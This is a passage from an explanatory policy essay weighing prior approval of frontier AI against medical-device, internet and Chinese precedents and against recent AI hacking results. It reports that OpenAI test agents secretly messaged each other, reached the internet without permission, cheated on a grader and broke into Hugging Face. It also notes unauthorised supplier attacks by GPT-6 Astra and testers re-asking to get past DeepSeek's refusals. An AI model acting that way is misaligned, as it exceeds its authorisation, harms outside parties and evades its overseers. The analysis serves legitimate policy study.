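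The fall in injuries is the most surprising result, and Rogers attributes it mainly to lawsuits. Makers of moderate-risk devices could often defend themselves in court by showing they had complied with FDA rules. When the FDA moved a device to the least regulated class, its maker lost that defence and had more reason to make the device safe. Safety improved more among large firms, which have assets for a court to seize, while more of the lawsuits against small firms ended in bankruptcy. Safety did not improve in a later group of devices, from 2015, whose makers had no such defence to lose.

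In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Matthew Fiedler found a problem with the injury data in an earlier version of that paper. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports only in 1996, around the time when many devices moved to light review. Earlier injury counts may therefore be a poor guide to what would have happened afterwards. Rogers has since divided injuries by the number of procedures for 15 device types, and the improvement remained.

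His evidence from 2015 doesn't fully answer Fiedler, though. If changing records had produced the earlier improvement, it would also have disappeared by 2015, when the records were more settled. The difference between large and small firms is better evidence for the role of lawsuits, because a change in the database would not obviously produce it.

Rogers also found that lighter review was safer for older types of device, because engineers already understood how they fail. His estimates suggest that moving a type from strict to moderate review stops making injuries worse once it has been on the market for about 30 years, and that moving it from moderate to light review does so after about 63 years. More than 80% of the types in the strictest class have already been on the market for over 30 years.

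Neither threshold is precise, and the FDA moved these devices partly because they looked relatively safe. Fiedler doubts that the results for devices moved out of the strictest class apply to those still in it. The findings are a good argument for relaxing review as a product becomes familiar, but not for skipping review of new products.

### What the internet's record can prove

Within two decades of the 1997 Framework, American companies led the world in internet search, social networks and cloud computing.

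Congress dealt with some harms fairly quickly, passing laws on children's online privacy in 1998 and spam in 2003. Other harms took much longer to address. An app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it, and the data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The public learned the scale of this in 2018, and the next year the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, about a month of the company's revenue.

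Websites that published people's intimate photographs without their consent became notorious around 2010, and Section 230 shielded many of them from lawsuits. Congress did not make platforms remove such pictures on request until the Take It Down Act of 2025. Congress also debated a general consumer privacy law for two decades without passing one, and states began to write their own.

It is hard to establish whether permissive rules caused the successes, because the United States had other advantages. The government had paid for much of the early network, and American start-ups had rich investors, strong universities and a huge market with one main language. Lifting the ban on commercial use clearly mattered, but that was a different policy from declining to set up an approval system.

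Europe's record supports the permissive side less than it first appears to. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 barred member states from requiring prior authorisation for online services and protected hosts from liability for illegal material they didn't know about. European founders could therefore launch websites without permission, as Americans could, yet Europe produced far fewer internet giants than the United States. Its privacy rules may have held companies back, but so may scarce investment and a market divided by language. China licensed websites and blocked many foreign competitors, and still produced Alibaba and Tencent.

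The comparison shows that the absence of an approval system can't explain why the American industry did so much better than the European one. Such a system could still have done harm, because an official who had to judge search engines in 1998 would probably have delayed some good ones.

Section 230 also makes the internet a poor test of releasing first and letting the courts correct the harm. The medical device makers in Rogers's data, by contrast, came under lighter review and became more exposed to lawsuits.

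### China's checks on public AI services

China requires an official check before many AI services open to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with regulators before release, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains. The procedure is officially called "filing", but it works much like prior approval because the service can't open until the filing is complete.

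A Chinese national standard has set the requirements in detail since November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). It is now the practical benchmark for registering a large model, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). Its 31 categories of risk include discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. Providers must also respect "core socialist values" and avoid content that the authorities prohibit (ABC Color, *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026).

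The standard grew out of technical guidance from February 2024, which covers both training data and model outputs. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* notes that some of the risks it covers, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, are widely recognised in other countries. The guidance required companies to test a model with at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. That threshold may be sensible for offensive or politically forbidden content, but it would be far too low for help with a biological weapon, where one bad answer could lead to serious harm.

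The rules also leave out much of what worries people about frontier AI. They cover services offered to the public, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that they don't apply to internal research and use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that China's regime covers AI outputs more completely than any other but does not cover agents at all. A Chinese company whose agents broke into another firm's systems during an internal test would not have violated the filing rule.

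The Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing by 31 October 2026. Local offices had registered another 955 applications that use models already on file. The national total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so nearly 500 services completed the filing in ten months. ABC Color cautions that these figures are not counts of models or companies.

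The totals leave out refusals, withdrawn applications and waiting times, which are needed to measure how much the system blocks or delays AI services. Apple's case suggests that the wait can be long. Its AI features completed registration on 8 July 2026, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*, more than 20 months after Apple launched them in the United States. Apple also had to arrange for the Chinese company Alibaba to supply some of the AI, so the filing rule may account for only part of the delay.

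China has developed a large AI industry under these rules. The Straits Times reported in *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) that more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by June 2026, and Chinese laboratories publish many of the world's best open models. This is good evidence against the claim that compulsory checks before release always cripple a country's AI industry.

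China's experience is much weaker evidence about the approval systems that American supporters want. China checks a service shortly before it opens, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without waiting. Testing answers for forbidden content is also quicker than showing that a model can't escape its developer's control. Nobody knows how strong Chinese AI would have been without the rules. Government support and the absence of most American chatbots from the Chinese market may have helped Chinese companies more than the filing requirement hurt them.

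China's record provides even less evidence about whether approval prevents catastrophes, because the checks are mostly for other harms. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the measures as important precedents, though aimed mainly at content and security harms.

### Findings that depend on narrow products

The most exact figures in the drug and device studies come from products with a limited use and countable results. Isakov and colleagues could calculate a threshold for pancreatic cancer because a trial tests one drug against one disease, and public data describe how much harm the disease does. Peltzman could measure the fall in new drugs because a chemical formula is either new or not. Rogers needed thousands of well-defined device types, an injury database, and products that stayed recognisably the same for decades. The 2.5% standard, the 61% fall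 and the 30-year threshold have no direct equivalent for a general-purpose model that changes every few months.

Rogers's findings about inexperienced firms and lawsuits probably depend less on the product, because fixed approval costs and the possibility of bankruptcy affect companies in any industry.

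## Whether frontier AI is an exceptional technology

Which lessons from drugs, devices and the internet apply to frontier AI depends on which of them it resembles. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts prior approval, or even a ban, for some technologies and permissionless release for others. Thierer would keep uranium out of most people's hands. Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, promises that nobody will take away ChatGPT. Two people with the same general views on regulation can therefore disagree about a frontier model because one sees it as very good software and the other as something closer to a virus laboratory.

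Whether frontier AI is classed as exceptional largely determines who has to justify a departure from the American default, but it doesn't settle every policy question. Ball opposes licensing AI even though he thinks it is unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is like earlier technologies but still accept strict rules for its use in medicine.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the fullest statement of the view that frontier AI is an ordinary technology. They see AI as a tool people can keep under control and expect its effects to spread at roughly the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. They consider it normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which were also important, and think governments should treat it accordingly.

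They predict slow change because inventing a technology is different from adopting it. A laboratory can improve its models in months, but businesses then have to build products on them, and people have to change how they work. Electric power barely affected American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

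AI spreads even more slowly in uses where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a hospital software company, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to be strict about such uses, as the FDA is with medical devices. They also think the threat of losing a licence helped keep self-driving car companies careful. But they object to requiring permission for the underlying general-purpose model.

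In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a model can prevent its own misuse, because it has too little context. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They argue that better defences are mail filters that catch the fraud and browsers that block the fake website, which already exist because they were built to stop human fraudsters.

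In their view, the most speculative risk they discuss is catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk could be zero and that research might show this. They argue that organisations give a system important responsibilities only after it has done well with minor ones, so a system that followed orders absurdly literally would fail long before it could do serious damage.

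For the dangers that remain, they recommend resilience. Most of the measures they list would help however AI develops. These include incident reporting, early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. Other measures, including support for open models and splitting oversight among several regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and prepare to change course.

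They also doubt that governments can find a compromise between the two views. Confining powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, that restriction would concentrate power and expose everyone to the same flaws in those companies' systems.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They hold limits on AI releases to a higher standard, based on three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it is precautionary, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention can count as extraordinary without having all three.

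The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5, sent a few weeks later, arguably had all three. A licensing law that Congress passed in the usual way would have only the first two. According to the essay, voluntary testing before release is fairly mild and could give defenders time to prepare if officials do it well.

The essay's main practical argument is that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military force. These efforts have worked as well as they have because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The techniques are widely known, and a determined country can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones,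 and perhaps eventually research.

American officials have tried to control information before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Leicht gives the best reply on enforcement. Advanced chips come from a few places, and a government that controls the chips could use the most capable AI to watch for rivals and stay ahead of them. Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, but the comparison works better for training a frontier model than for running a copy of one, which takes much less hardware. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo this arrangement, and that the damage would be worse in a country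 that had relied on it and neglected its other defences.

### The case that AI is different

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls the 2025 essay one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI, and agrees that much of what worries people about it is normal. In earlier periods, railways produced bubbles, engines displaced farm workers, and coal mining was chaotic before safety rules caught up. He also found the economy much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, with average growth and American unemployment below 5%.

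He then asks what would follow if they were wrong. Cars could not design better cars, but if AI systems can build their successors, each generation could speed up the next. Past technologies would then be a poor guide to how much time people have to adapt. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI systems will be able to build their successors by 2028 at 60%.

Thompson's other reason, as Narayanan and Kapoor report it, is that even AI's developers don't foresee the dangers that emerge. He concludes that the government must therefore stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that he doesn't say which restrictions he wants.

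The slow spread of AI through businesses protects workers from sudden change, but they concede to him that an attacker can use a new model the day it appears, without persuading a hospital or a factory to adopt anything. For deliberate misuse, their argument depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Their best-supported claim, that adoption is slow, therefore offers little reassurance about cyberattacks and engineered viruses, the harms that supporters of prior approval most want to prevent.

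Ball reached his view that "AI really is different" after Anthropic announced Mythos. He considers models like it both weapons and the next big thing in software, so he rejects nationalisation, which would keep a useful product from most of the economy.

Others draw the nuclear comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor resist. In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, and Sanders said that AI development should be considered a national emergency. The Associated Press, which reported both, also cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Many who hold that view might still reject controls as strict as those on uranium.

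### Mythos and the race to repair

Anthropic's account of Mythos supports part of Thompson's argument. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, say they did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to produce a working attack overnight, and it had one by morning.

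The improvement was also abrupt. Anthropic's previous model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. A month before the announcement, the company had written that its best model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Ball, however, says that Mythos was about on trend for its size and computing power, and that people had forecast expert-level hacking by AI for years. The two accounts are compatible because forecasters knew what kind of danger was coming, but not which model would bring it. A legislature can therefore write a rule about hacking in advance, but a regulator will struggle to tell which models the rule should cover until it has tested them.

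The same ability can also be used to repair software. Carlini and colleagues recall that automated tools for finding flaws caused alarm when they first appeared and are now a routine part of defence. They expect AI to favour defenders eventually, after a transition that may be "tumultuous". Anthropic tried to help defenders through that transition by giving them the model first, under Project Glasswing.

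*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in roughly a month. Firefox's developers fixed 271 in one release, over ten times as many as they had found in an earlier release with Anthropic's previous model. A scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects found thousands more.

Repairs were much slower, because people have to check each report, write a fix and get users to install it. Anthropic had told the volunteers who maintain open-source software about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some asked the company to slow down. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, so the low figure partly reflects timing. Companies repairing their own code did better, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model.

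The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds the low number of repairs suspicious and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without publishing details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Other evidence supports him at least in part. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's model reached a similar level in AISI's tests, and AISI dates both models' big improvements to April.

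Opponents of prior approval say this shows that restricting Mythos achieved little. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) argues that Anthropic controlled access to one model while the ability spread within weeks. Pethokoukis's *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026) grants that Mythos changed the political debate but argues that the right policy is still the same.

They are right that no company can keep such an ability to itself for long. But the early access was useful because partners used it to find thousands of flaws before models like Mythos became widely available. It would have been more useful with more people to repair the flaws, and a regulator's veto would not provide those people. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

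### The break-in at Hugging Face

Mythos is dangerous mainly in the hands of a criminal, but the July break-in at Hugging Face involved no criminal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model the company had never meant to release did most of the damage. OpenAI was testing how well the model could hack, with weaker safeguards than those on a public product.

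Two months earlier, in mid-May, an agent in a training run had left a note for other agents on a shared internal system, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. By the end of the month, agents had reached the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this. But the people handling a security problem on the same system in early July did not know that agents were using it to exchange messages. They closed the holes they knew about, and the tests resumed.

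Within days the agents were in contact again, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments.

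The agents had a trivial motive for attacking Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, and almost all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. But after reading about the test online, they believed the grader would also check how they had found the answers, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so they gained nothing by continuing. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but it went on looking for a solution.

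This counts against part of the ordinary view. Narayanan and Kapoor expected an AI system to earn serious responsibilities by behaving well in small ones. OpenAI had not given these agents internet access, but they found a way to get it. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay also mentions a game-playing program that learned to circle an area collecting points instead of finishing a boat race. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that agents with this fault will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. OpenAI's agents were both in July, and the company uses the same boat race to explain what happened.

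A rule on internal testing would apply to the developer whose own agents did the damage, so the company could not claim it was being held responsible for a crime someone else committed with its tool.

The case for resilience holds up better. The agents got in partly by using login details left exposed on the internet, a common lapse with a routine fix. But they also exploited previously unknown flaws, which a company can't repair in time no matter how promptly it updates its software.

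A check at release would have been useless because there was no release. Of the forms of prior approval now under discussion, only those covering training and internal use could have applied in time. Under Salvador's plan, a regulator would have checked OpenAI's security before training began. The regulator might still have missed the danger, since OpenAI's own staff saw some of the warning signs and did not grasp their importance. A duty to report such signs promptly to outside evaluators would have had a better chance of exposing it, and would not require developers to get permission.

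Correcting problems afterward worked only a little better. OpenAI locked away the model's weights, delayed training runs and published what it had learned, and the known damage was limited. But its alarm came eight days after the agents first got in.

People who worked on the case disagree that it was a routine accident. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Sam Altman called it a significant security incident and that his company called it "unprecedented". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. One of the three, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

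Someone who shares Wildavsky's views could answer that this is trial and error working properly, because the whole industry learned something from a limited failure. That answer is reasonable only if other developers apply the lesson before their own models reach the same level. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach it soon.

Having a government run the tests wouldn't remove the danger either. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during one of its own routine hacking tests. An approval agency would have to run such tests on every powerful model, so it would need security at least as good as the laboratories'. AISI also found in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that Astra is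 better at staying within its authorised scope.

### The December test

The two Astra models' success at Zero Energy is better evidence of what a model can do with nobody steering it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance in hacking ability since April. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in June, failed the test, and AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra by late September.

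The researchers gave the models only an objective. According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. This is good evidence that general-purpose systems can find dangerous methods that nobody taught them.

The conditions matter just as much for how people should respond. Besides having no security team to defend it, the network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems like those found in a real company. Its software was also missing the latest updates. But Mathur notes that the models had no internet access or login details. The goal was narrow, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

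An alert security team might therefore have stopped them, which supports the case for resilience. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to repair flaws within hours, remove unnecessary internet connections, monitor their networks continuously and redo any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. Its deputy technology chief said that only the urgency of this advice was new, according to Engadget.

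### How far open models trail

The strength of the "no bottleneck" argument depends largely on how soon a dangerous ability turns up in a model that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar range for October 2026. The results vary with the test:

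| What the test measures | Open models | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| A simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking ability overall (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The Chinese company Z.ai makes both GLM models, and no American approval law could stop it from publishing weights. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model from a few months earlier, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

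The lag may change. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The two agencies still judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended businesses by itself once it had access to their networks.

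A lag this short weakens the case for prior approval, especially slow approval. The 45-day review in the AI Safety Board bill would take up between a fifth and a little over a third of a four-to-seven-month lead. If a review took a year, people could probably download an equally capable foreign model before Americans could buy the domestic one. The delay would have kept the better tool from defenders for months while hindering attackers very little.

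However, the lag also depends on policy. Leicht mentions the possibility of "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. If followers catch up partly in this way, delaying a release or limiting access could lengthen the lead. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders who have the closed models to prepare, so a short review that gives hospitals and banks early access makes good use of that time. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks open models could match the December results in 2027.

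Investors in AI have argued against special limits on open models. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that the law should punish people who misuse open models rather than restrict the models. It cites a Biden-era federal report that assessed how much risk open models add beyond closed ones and recommended monitoring without restrictions. Added risk is the right thing to measure, but that report came out long before any model could complete AISI's simulated attack. The added risk has grown with the models' hacking abilities, and AISI calls the risk of misuse from publishing the weights of such models "persistent and irreversible".

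All these measurements concern hacking, where defenders can repair a flaw in days or weeks. A population can't become immune to a new pathogen that quickly. On biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker who has the information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and other biological materials, tracking dangerous supplies, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would apply whichever model an attacker used, and even if the attacker used none. They would also give defenders more time than a software flaw does, though nobody has shown that they would stop a skilled attacker.

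This kind of resilience costs money, and many agencies, companies and hospitals have to act to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government is bad at building it, and that restricting a few companies is easier because a president can do it alone. In May they found little federal action on resilience beyond a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination on cyber risks. They warn that if the government neglects this work, it will be forced into extraordinary measures that impose heavier burdens and protect people less.
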